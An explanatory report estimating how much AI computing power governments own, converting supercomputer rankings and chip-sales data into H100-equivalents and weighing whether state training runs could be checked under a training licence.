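# Government-owned supercomputers and sovereign AI compute: how much states own and whether it could be checked against a training licence

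## What government-owned AI compute is and what a training licence would check

Government-owned AI compute (computing power) means computers that are fast enough to train or run modern AI systems and belong to a government, a public agency, a public university or an intergovernmental body. Examples include Frontier and El Capitan at national laboratories in the United States, JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain. Scientists also use these machines for climate models, materials research and weapons physics.

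Some AI governance proposals would require a developer to hold a licence before training a very large model, and would rely on the companies that rent out computing power to notice anyone who trains without one. Those companies would not see training that a state runs on its own supercomputer. The size of this gap depends on how much computing power states own, and the usual figures for that come in units that are easy to misread.

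### FLOP, FLOP/s and precision

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A machine's speed is the number of these it performs each second, FLOP/s. A petaflop machine does 10^15 a second and an exaflop machine 10^18. The size of a training run is a total, with no "per second" in it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds × utilisation

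Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice, often well under half. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 FLOP as the size at which developers had to report a training run to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of this size would need around 60,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the time, running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 with the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed and about 19,000 with its 8-bit speed. Estimates of who could train what are therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of three, even when ownership of the chips is not in dispute.

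The number of bits, or precision, is how many binary digits the machine uses to store each number. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare it to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The short form loses detail but takes less memory and computation. Physical simulations often need 64 bits. AI training works with much less precise numbers. It used mostly 32 bits until the 2010s, then 16, and developers have been moving part of the work to 8.

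Chips are far faster at low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers in its matrix units, and at 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a fixed pattern, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion, which engineers call the dense speed. Even careful sources mix the two. The research group Epoch AI gives the H100 as 59 times faster on 8-bit integers than on 32-bit numbers, which fits the sparse figure; the dense figure would make it about 30 times faster.

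This is why one machine can have two quoted speeds that differ a hundredfold. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives Isambard-AI over 21 exaflops of "AI performance" and around 200 petaflops of traditional performance. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* puts the second figure at 216 petaflops on Linpack, the test behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, in which a machine solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Lockwood's *Isambard AI* notes that the 21 exaflops are 8-bit. They also appear to assume sparsity, since 5,448 chips at 3,958 trillion operations per second each come to 21.6 exaflops. Without sparsity, the figure is 10.8 exaflops at 8 bits and 5.4 at 16 bits, which is still the safer assumption for much training. The 16-bit figure is 25 times the Linpack result. The rest of the gap arises because 64-bit arithmetic is slow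 on these chips and because Linpack measures a speed the machine reached, while the other figures are theoretical peaks.

Scientific computing centres distinguish strictly between 64-bit and lower-precision performance. In 2021 Summit, then the second-fastest machine in the Top500, reached 1.15 exaflops on a mixed-precision test. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Benchmarking mixed precision performance* (2021) explained that this did not make Summit an exascale computer, a term for machines that reach one exaflop at 64 bits. Chip makers have no reason to be as strict. Google's figure of 42.5 exaflops for one "pod" of its Ironwood chips is based on low-precision formats, as R&D World pointed out.

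No fixed factor converts Linpack exaflops into 8-bit exaflops. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's publicly owned Fugaku are close on Linpack, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaflops. But Fugaku has no graphics processors or similar chips, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8 bits. The choice of precision also changes estimates that governments act on. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026, depending on whether one counts the newest Nvidia chips at 4 bits or 8.

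### H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is simple:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit speed of each ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, for example, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e, because each does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

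The formula gives older chips low scores, and many public machines contain them. Frontier uses AMD's MI250X, which AMD rates at 383 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, while the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. By the 8-bit formula, Frontier comes to roughly 7,280 H100e. Pilz and colleagues, who in one comparison divide 16-bit speed by 16-bit speed, get 14,566 for the same machine, and they warn that H100e "is not a standardized measurement". Both figures are valid, but the higher one compares Frontier with H100s doing 16-bit training, and the lower one with H100s used by developers who have learned to train at 8 bits.

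Both are also theoretical peaks. A machine whose internal network is too slow for its chips will train a large model badly, although Pilz and colleagues think an owner can usually fix this for 10 to 20% of the system's cost. Software matters too. AMD's later MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but the analysts they cite judged it less useful for large-scale training. A count in H100e is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a public machine could do.

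### Two tests of "frontier-relevant"

Most government-owned computers are too small to matter for a licence on the largest training runs. Two tests can identify the ones that do, but they sometimes give different results.

One absolute test is whether the machine could exceed a licence threshold within about six months. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 34% utilisation, that takes about 19,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 9,400 at 8-bit. The six-month period is a judgement about how long an operator would dedicate a whole machine to a single job.

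The other is relative. A machine meets it by reaching at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI system. Pilz and colleagues used this rule to decide which machines belonged in their dataset. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, which set the threshold at 2,000 H100e. Their trend line put the leading system at 500,000 H100e by June 2026, which would raise the threshold to 5,000. By November 2026 Epoch AI was naming SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. If it has outgrown the trend, the threshold is higher still.

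The tests give different results for Frontier. Running continuously for six months at 34% utilisation, it would do about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, short of 10^26, which would take nearly eight months. Under the relative test, it exceeds a threshold of 5,000 H100e by either way of counting. Isambard-AI, at about 5,400 H100e, is close to that threshold and would do at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, even at 8-bit precision.

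The absolute threshold stays where lawmakers set it, so each new generation of public machines passes it more easily. The relative threshold rises with the speed of the leading system, which has grown about 2.5 times a year, so a public machine that nobody upgrades soon falls below it. Frontier was the leading system in the dataset in June 2023, but less than two years later it had 7% of the leader's 16-bit speed. The absolute threshold matters for whether a state could break a licensing rule, while the relative threshold is a better guide to whether anyone would be alarmed if it did.

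### Owning, leasing, controlling and funding

Newspapers and ministers often call all state-backed computing "sovereign AI", regardless of who owns the machines. The term covers four kinds of relationship between a state and the machines.

| Relation | Legal owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ownership | A public body | Frontier, which belongs to the US Department of Energy |
| Leasing or hosting | A company, with the machine on a public site or reserved for public use | The weather supercomputer that Microsoft provides to Britain's Met Office as a service |
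| State control | A company that a state or its sovereign wealth fund controls | Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 |
| Funding alone | A private company | The AI chips that Japan's Sakura Internet bought with help from the economy ministry |

The user of a machine may be neither its owner nor its operator. OpenAI uses more computing power than many countries contain, and, according to Epoch AI, its cloud partners own virtually all of it. A public laboratory can likewise own a machine, have a contractor operate it day to day and lend it to a private developer for a month.

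Datasets sometimes mix these relations. Pilz and colleagues class owners as public (a government body or university), private (a company) or mixed (joint ownership, or a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government). Read literally, that rule classes a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund as private. An accurate count of publicly owned machines can therefore miss most of the machines that a Gulf state, for example, could direct.

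### How a training licence would work

No international licence for training runs exists. Proposals for one generally start with a threshold in total FLOP, below which nobody would need permission. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that training compute suits this purpose because it is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before a run, and others can verify it afterwards. Very large runs also cost millions of dollars and need specialised hardware, so the rule would affect few people.

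A developer planning a run above the threshold would then apply for a licence, stating how large the run will be, where it will take place and what safeguards the developer has. The regulator would approve the run, with a limit, or refuse it. Finally, someone who can observe the machine would need to check that the run matches the approval.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies play part of that role, much as banks must identify their customers. In a more developed version by Heim and colleagues, the cloud company would ask a large customer what it intends to run, compare the answer with what the hardware does, and flag any mismatch to the regulator. It could also refuse to start a run that lacks approval, or pause one that exceeds its limit.

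### Why a cloud company can check its customer

The company already records which chips the customer had and for how many hours, so that it can bill for them. Heim and colleagues judge these records very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time gives an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used. If that limit is below the threshold, no further check is needed. If it is above, the company can look at more detailed data, such as power draw, traffic between chips and the chips' own counts of operations performed.

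It can often tell what kind of job is running, too. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside internet. Researchers trained classifiers on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, and the classifiers could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about that result because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, nobody was trying to hide anything, and a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator.

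A determined customer could disguise the pattern by accepting a slower run, or split the run between several providers so that each sees only a part. Providers would have to share information to catch a split run. A provider also cannot normally see the customer's code or data, so it can tell whether a run was about the approved size, but not whether the developer used the approved dataset or carried out a promised safety test.

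The provider has leverage because it controls the hardware. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* stresses that a cloud company supplies computing power from moment to moment and can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. Someone who has bought the chips outright does not depend on a supplier in this way.

### When owner, user and regulator are the same state

The check works because the cloud company and its customer are different parties, and the company has its own reasons to obey the law. Heim and colleagues already see a problem when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from fast progress and so have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. These remedies all depend on a government with authority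 over the firm.

When a state trains a model on its own machine, there is little authority above it to enforce a licence. A national laboratory still logs jobs, power and chip-hours much as a cloud company does, perhaps in more detail because scientists compete for time on the machine. But those logs belong to the state being inspected. The state also controls the body that would cut off an unlicensed run, and a fine would only move money from one public account to another.

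A regulator in one ministry may be willing to inspect a laboratory under another, and that could satisfy a domestic law. It would do much less for an international licence, which is meant to reassure other governments, because they would have to trust a report that one part of a rival state had written about another.

Other states would have some leverage through the chip supply. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which countries get advanced chips only if they accept common oversight. This could put pressure on a state that imports its hardware, but little on the United States, whose firms design most of it. Heim and colleagues also expect the growth of sovereign compute to work against common oversight, because a country that relies on its own machines may care less about common rules.

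How well an outside company can serve as a checkpoint depends on how the state is involved. A private cloud company that receives public funding can still fully serve as one. When the state leases a machine, a company still holds the usage records, but the contract or secrecy law may stop it from showing them to a foreigner. A state-controlled company can produce invoices like any other provider, but its largest customer and its shareholder may both answer to the same cabinet. Only direct state ownership can remove the outside company entirely, and even then a contractor may run the machine day to day.

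## What supercomputer rankings and chip counts show

The best-known public record of large government computers is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. Operators run a standard test and submit the result. Because each entry names the site, the hardware and the speed, the ranking is a natural place to start counting. But its scores are for 64-bit arithmetic, so the machines must be recounted in H100-equivalents to compare them with a licence threshold.

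### The list of November 2026

The fastest machine in the TOP500 list announced on 16 November (TOP500, 2026) is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, with 2.198 exaflops. Four others reach one exaflop. El Capitan (1.809), Frontier (1.353) and Aurora (1.012) are at United States national laboratories, and JUPITER (1.000) is in Germany. The top ten is the same as in June. Only 27 of the 500 systems are new, the fewest in the ranking's history. The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new systems a year earlier.

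Seven of the top ten systems are at public laboratories or national computing centres. The other three are Microsoft's Eagle and two machines at the Italian oil and gas company Eni. The ranking may overstate governments' share of the world's large computers. Its organisers, quoted from the trade outlet Network World in 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026), attribute its low turnover to new hardware going into large AI clusters, few of which ever appear in the ranking. The combined speed of all 500 systems rose 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The leading AI system has been growing about 2.5 times a year.

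ServerNews also reports that 291 of the 500 systems contain accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many simple calculations at once. The other 209 have only ordinary processors, and nearly all of them are far too slow at low precision to matter for a training licence.

### What HPL and HPL-MxP measure

The test behind the ranking, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a huge table of numbers, almost none of them zero. The program splits A into two triangular tables, a step called LU factorisation, then finds the unknowns one after another by substitution. With n unknowns, this takes about ⅔n³ operations, nearly all of them in the factorisation. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak, which is possible because multiplying large blocks of numbers keeps a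 processor busy with few interruptions.

A companion test, HPL-MxP, has the machine solve the same kind of problem to the same accuracy, but lets it do part of the work in lower-precision arithmetic. According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), the program may do the factorisation with numbers as short as 16 bits, which gives a rough answer. It then repeatedly measures and corrects the error until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. The equations are also somewhat easier, because the program can factorise them without reordering the rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers.

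The HPL-MxP score counts all ⅔n³ operations, even though the machine does most of them at low precision. The ratio of a machine's HPL-MxP score to its HPL score should therefore follow how much faster its hardware is at low precision, according to *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024). On Aurora, for example, the GPUs did the factorisation in a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and the CPUs did the corrections in 64-bit, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026). Aurora scored 11.64 exaflops, 11.5 times its HPL result.

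The two tests rank the leading machines differently. The HPL-MxP scores here come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (June 2026).

| Machine | HPL (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

The largest ratio on the June list was 24.4, for CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank. HPL-MxP is closer to AI training than HPL is, since training also consists largely of multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers. But unlike a training run, it does not require the machine to read in a dataset, save its progress or keep running for three months.

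### Why LineShine's rank is a poor guide

LineShine has no accelerators. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on the machine, reports that it has 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make it up), each with two LX2 processors. At 304 cores per processor, that matches the ranking's total of 13,789,440 cores. One LX2 does 60.3 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and twice that, 120.6 trillion, on 32-bit numbers. An H100 gains much more from shorter numbers, as its matrix units are nearly fifteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 64.

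LineShine's published figures do not include a 16-bit peak, but they can be used to estimate its range. The machine's 32-bit peak is about 5.5 exaflops. Its higher HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflops means that it must have used shorter numbers for much of the work, and that its 16-bit peak must be at least 7.92 exaflops. If the speed doubles again between 32 and 16 bits, the peak is 10.9 exaflops. This range is equivalent to between 8,000 and 11,000 H100s.

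Microsoft's Eagle is seventh in the TOP500, with about a quarter of LineShine's HPL score. Its core count implies 14,400 H100s, so it is probably faster than LineShine for AI training. Experts told Reuters in June that leading the TOP500 does not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

The machine ranked first in the TOP500 also leads HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data through memory than on raw arithmetic. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, takes this as evidence that the machine's builders were not aiming only for a high Linpack score. But an inspectorate that used the TOP500 to decide which machines to visit would start with this one, which would need about ten months or more, at 34% utilisation, for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

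### Counting the chips in six public machines

Chip counts are a better basis. The main example here covers the four exascale machines in the United States and Germany, plus Alps in Switzerland and Isambard-AI in Britain. The TOP500 (2026) table lists cores rather than chips, but it counts the compute units inside an accelerator as cores, so anyone who knows how a node is built can calculate the number of chips from the number of cores.

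El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A chip, which has 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units, 252 in all. Dividing the machine's 11,340,000 cores by 252 gives 45,000 chips. A Frontier node has one 64-core processor and four MI250X accelerators with 220 units each, 944 in all, which gives 9,604 nodes and 38,416 accelerators. An Aurora node has two 52-core processors and six Intel GPUs with 128 units each, which gives 10,624 nodes and 63,744 GPUs. JUPITER and Alps use Nvidia's GH200, which has 72 processor cores and 132 GPU units, giving 23,536 and 10,400 chips respectively. Each division comes out as a whole number, which is a good sign that the layouts are right. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips.

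The conversion then needs each chip's peak speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, list the MI300A at 981 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,961 trillion at 8 bits, almost the same as an H100. They also confirm that Frontier's MI250X, at 383 trillion, has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The GPU in a GH200 belongs to the H100 generation and counts as one H100. Intel's nominal figure for Aurora's GPU is 839 trillion at 16 bits, and this chip also lacks 8-bit floating point. For El Capitan at 16 bits the sum is:

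45,000 chips × 981 ÷ 989.5 ≈ 44,600 H100e

The 8-bit column below divides by 1,979 instead. For Frontier and Aurora, that column repeats the 16-bit speed, because their chips are no faster with shorter floating-point numbers. The last column gives the time each machine would need for 10^26 FLOP if it did nothing else and achieved 34% utilisation.

| Machine | Accelerators | H100e at 16-bit | H100e at 8-bit | Days to 10^26 FLOP (16-bit / 8-bit) |
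|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 44,600 | 44,600 | 77 / 39 |
| Frontier | 38,416 | 14,900 | 7,400 | 231 / 231 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 54,000 | 27,000 | 64 / 64 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 23,500 | 23,500 | 146 / 73 |
| Alps | 10,400 | 10,400 | 10,400 | 331 / 165 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 632 / 316 |
| Total | | about 153,000 | about 118,000 | |

Frontier comes out about 2% higher than in the estimate by Pilz and colleagues, whose figure implies roughly 37,600 accelerators.

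The figure for Aurora is the least certain. Its theoretical peak in the TOP500 list is 1.98 exaflops, or about 31 trillion 64-bit operations per second for each GPU, while Intel's nominal figure for the chip is 52 trillion. The difference suggests that the GPUs run at a lower clock speed than Intel used for its figures. If their 16-bit speed is lower in the same proportion, Aurora is equivalent to about 32,000 H100e, and the 16-bit total falls to about 131,000.

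El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER meet the absolute test of "frontier-relevant" (10^26 FLOP within about six months) at either precision. Alps meets it only if its users train at 8 bits, and then with about two weeks to spare. Frontier and Isambard-AI still fall short.

### The comparison with Colossus

The six public machines together have about three quarters of the computing speed of xAI's Colossus at 16-bit precision and about 60% at 8-bit, based on the 200,000 H100-class chips Colossus had in March 2025. They are in four countries, so no one could use them as a single machine. El Capitan alone had less than a quarter of Colossus's speed.

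The gap has widened since then. According to Cozma, Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, has more than 550,000 GPUs from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If each counts as two H100s, which is a low estimate, Colossus 2 has more than 1.1 million H100e, at least seven times the total for the six public machines.

This also changes the result of the relative test. With Colossus 2 as the leader, the 1% bar is at least 11,000 H100e. El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER are well above it. Frontier exceeds it at 16-bit precision but not at 8-bit. Alps is just under it, and Isambard-AI, which opened only in 2025, has about half the required compute. The two tests therefore identify the same three machines, and those three matter much more for a licensing regime than the total does.

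### How much of the peak a training run could use

The HPL-MxP scores give some idea of how far real performance falls below these theoretical peaks. Frontier scored about 77% of its 16-bit peak and El Capitan 38%. Aurora scored about 24% of the nominal peak of the nodes that took part. *Aurora* (2025) reports that the run used 9,500 nodes, or about 89% of the machine. Aurora and Frontier have almost the same score, although Aurora has more than three times as many H100e in the table above. The three American machines reached 35% of their combined peak. This is close to the 34% assumed for training, but the individual machines vary widely.

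Software accounts for part of the loss. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran timed matrix multiplication on the MI300A with AMD's own software libraries and got at most about 60% of the advertised peak at 16 bits and 55% at 8 bits. When they ran Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, switching from 16 bits to 8 slowed a complete layer to 0.86 times its 16-bit speed, because the software converted the numbers in a separate step that took more time than the faster arithmetic saved. They were running a finished model rather than training one, and better software could combine the two steps. Still, the 77 days that the table gives for El Capitan at 16 bits are more believable than the 39 days at 8.

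Memory and the network matter as well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained a model of atoms and molecules on LineShine and another Chinese machine, CNIS, scaling up from an eighth of each machine to all of it. Efficiency stayed above 90% on both machines when the job grew in proportion to the hardware, but fell to 51% on LineShine and 54% on CNIS when the job stayed the same size. In the second case, eight times the hardware was only about four times faster. Training a large language model falls somewhere between these cases, because processing more data at each step helps only up to a point.

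The best rate measured in the LineShine runs was 1.2 exaflops, 24% of the 32-bit peak of the 20,480 nodes used. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take more than two and a half years. A language model would run faster than the model tested, which needs 32-bit numbers and an unusual kind of derivative.

Most of these corrections lower the estimate, which supports treating the table as an upper limit for the six machines. Operators could recover some of the loss with better software, but they would also have to turn away every other user for months.

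### Machines that are missing from the list

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. The Next Platform names the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that have stayed out. Commercial AI clusters are mostly absent too, and Cozma asks why Colossus 2 is not listed. Leaving out commercial clusters makes the public share look far too large, though it does not affect the count of public machines. Governments host seven of the top ten systems, but the six machines in the table amount to about 1% of the more than 15 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide.

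Missing Chinese entries are a more serious problem for a count of state compute. China has 18 systems on the November list and the United States has 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 notes that LineShine was the only big Chinese system reported. Yet Cozma mentions two more exascale machines in China, Sunway OceanLight and CNIS, that have never been entered.

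Zhou and colleagues describe CNIS in enough detail to convert its capacity to H100e. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in total, and each accelerator does 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 21,400 H100e, nearly as much as JUPITER and between 1.9 and 2.7 times as much as LineShine. CNIS could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 160 days at 34% utilisation, so it passes the absolute test. Of the two Chinese machines, CNIS therefore matters more for AI training, although it is not in the ranking. Adding both to the table, whoever owns them, would bring the 16-bit total to between 182,000 and 185,000 H100e, still less than Colossus had in March 2025.

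Some public machines on the list are missing from the table. South Korea's Hangang, the fastest newcomer in November, uses the same GH200 chips as Alps, and its HPL score suggests it has about 8,000 of them. Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo rank close to it. So does Lux, a new United States Department of Energy machine that entered at number 14, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Japan's Fugaku is in the top ten but has no accelerators, and would add only about 2,000 H100e. With machines like these included, the public total could well pass 200,000 H100e at 16 bits, but it would still be a small fraction of Colossus 2.

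Secret machines are harder to account for. Some computers used for classified work are listed, such as El Capitan, which helps to maintain the American nuclear stockpile and whose laboratory publishes its scores. But an intelligence agency or a military has little reason to enter a machine, and LineShine shows how large an unlisted system can be. In April 2026, two months before LineShine entered the ranking in first place, Zhou and colleagues described training on more than 20,000 of its nodes. If its operators had published nothing, El Capitan would still be first in the TOP500. A hidden machine of that size would need tens of thousands of processors and, going by LineShine, about 42 megawatts of electricity, and outsiders are more likely to notice those than a missing benchmark result.

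## What datasets of chips, clusters and budgets show

The TOP500 contains only the machines that operators choose to enter, so some researchers search news articles, company announcements and technical papers for large clusters of AI chips. This gives an owner for each machine but misses most of the world's chips. Other researchers start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and try to work out who bought them, which covers nearly all the chips but leaves many of the buyers unnamed.

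### The search for clusters

In the best-known search, Pilz and colleagues ran automated web queries for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to March 2025 in twelve-day windows. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 websites. The researchers checked these by hand and added machines from the TOP500 and other lists. The final dataset has about 500 systems dated 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones. Each has AI chips on a single campus and met the 1% test when it began operating.

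The ownership figures cover 470 machines, excluding duplicates, doubtful cases and machines that were still only planned. Public owners had about 60% of the total 16-bit speed in 2019 and about 15% in March 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80% over the same period. The remaining 5% or so in 2025 was in a mixed category, which includes private projects with over 25% government funding.

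These categories don't quite match legal ownership. "Public" includes all universities, even private ones. The mixed category seems broader in practice than the 25% rule suggests, since Epoch AI's published version of the dataset lists a planned site of Saudi Arabia's Humain as "Public/Private".

The speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9 times a year and that of the leading company machines 2.7 times. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the dataset, had 22% of the speed of Colossus in March 2025. If those trends had continued, the leading public machine would have had about 12% of the speed of the leading company machine by November 2026. But El Capitan has only about 4% of the speed of Colossus 2, even on the low estimate of 1.1 million H100e for that site, and no government is known to have opened a faster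 machine than El Capitan since March 2025.

Money explains much of this. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Frontier and El Capitan at about $600 million each and that of Colossus at $7 billion. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed for about 9% of the hardware cost, probably in part because American national laboratories get large discounts. According to a report that Pilz and colleagues cite, industrial buyers have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for their chips. But a government usually builds only a few large machines, for research, while a big technology company may build dozens because it also serves millions of users.

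### Why 15% is probably too high

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on comparing their chip counts with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many each large company owned. They found between 20 and 37% of all H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of Google's TPU chips. They found 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own and none of Apple's.

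A search like this finds public machines more easily than private ones. A national laboratory has spent public money and wants scientists to apply for time on its machine, so it publishes the number of chips. A company that runs chips for its own products gains little from describing them and may help a competitor by doing so. Pilz and colleagues therefore think their dataset covers government machines much better than industry ones, which makes the public share too high. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a separate count of Nvidia chips by owner, has the same imbalance, with exact figures for national machines and rough estimates for much larger private fleets.

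The dataset's figures give an idea of how large the error could be. Public machines made up 15% of the capacity in the dataset, which covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. If the search found every public machine, public machines would make up 1.5 to 3% of the world's capacity. If it found only half of public capacity, they would make up 3 to 6%.

The error could be different for China. Pilz and colleagues keep their method for finding Chinese machines secret, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost content or began serving malware. The published entries have no names and only rounded specifications, so outsiders can't check whether a particular machine belongs to a ministry, a city or a company.

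### A ceiling from chip sales

Sales data can account for chips whose owners don't disclose them. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has delivered, mainly from the manufacturers' reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers using financial filings and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100e. Its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running.

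Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total. Epoch AI also gives figures for three other American companies: the chip-rental company CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI and the carmaker Tesla. Subtracting all these companies' holdings from the total leaves an upper limit on what governments outside China could own.

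| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | about 20 |
| Five American companies | 14.2 |
| Chinese companies | about 1.0 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 |

The remaining 16% or so is a loose ceiling on the share that states own, because most of those chips almost certainly belong to companies too. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but lists smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI ("neoclouds"), businesses that buy their own chips, "sovereign AI" projects, and scientific bodies such as the American national laboratories. Neoclouds may have more than half of the group's Nvidia chips. But CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, many of the chips would remain unaccounted for.

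Smuggling may account for some of them. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. These chips would be counted in the last row of the table even though they are in China. Nobody knows how many of them, if any, a Chinese state body owns.

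Epoch AI judges that companies rather than states own most of the machines in sovereign AI projects, even where a national government champions the project, and it describes "sovereign AI" as a marketing term. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main sources of this revenue.

This ceiling may be too low. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without legal criteria, and its "China" category covers buyers based in China, some of which the state may own or control. If all of their chips counted as the state's, the ceiling would rise to 4.3 million H100e, or about 21%. The owners data also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so the 20 million total excludes Aurora's Intel GPUs and LineShine's processors. Adding those two machines would raise the ceiling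 by at most 65,000 H100e.

### How 15% becomes about 1%

Known public machines add up to more than 200,000 H100e at 16-bit precision, which is 1% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025 and at most 1.7% of those in operation. Most of the difference between this and Pilz and colleagues' figure of 15% disappears once their figure is converted to an amount of computing power.

The American machines in the dataset have a combined speed of 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about three quarters of the total, so the whole dataset comes to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The 15% owned by public bodies equals about 184,000 H100s at 16 bits. The machine-by-machine count is only a little higher, and it includes JUPITER and Isambard-AI, which the ownership figures for March 2025 leave out or count only in part. Both approaches give a similar figure for publicly owned computing power but compare it with different totals.

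Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so it must have been around 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. 184,000 H100e is 2.7% of that, within the range of 1.5 to 3% for a search that found every public machine. According to Epoch AI, total public capacity had been growing by a factor of 1.8 a year. If it kept growing at that rate while the world's stock tripled, the public share would have fallen to between 1 and 2% by the end of 2025.

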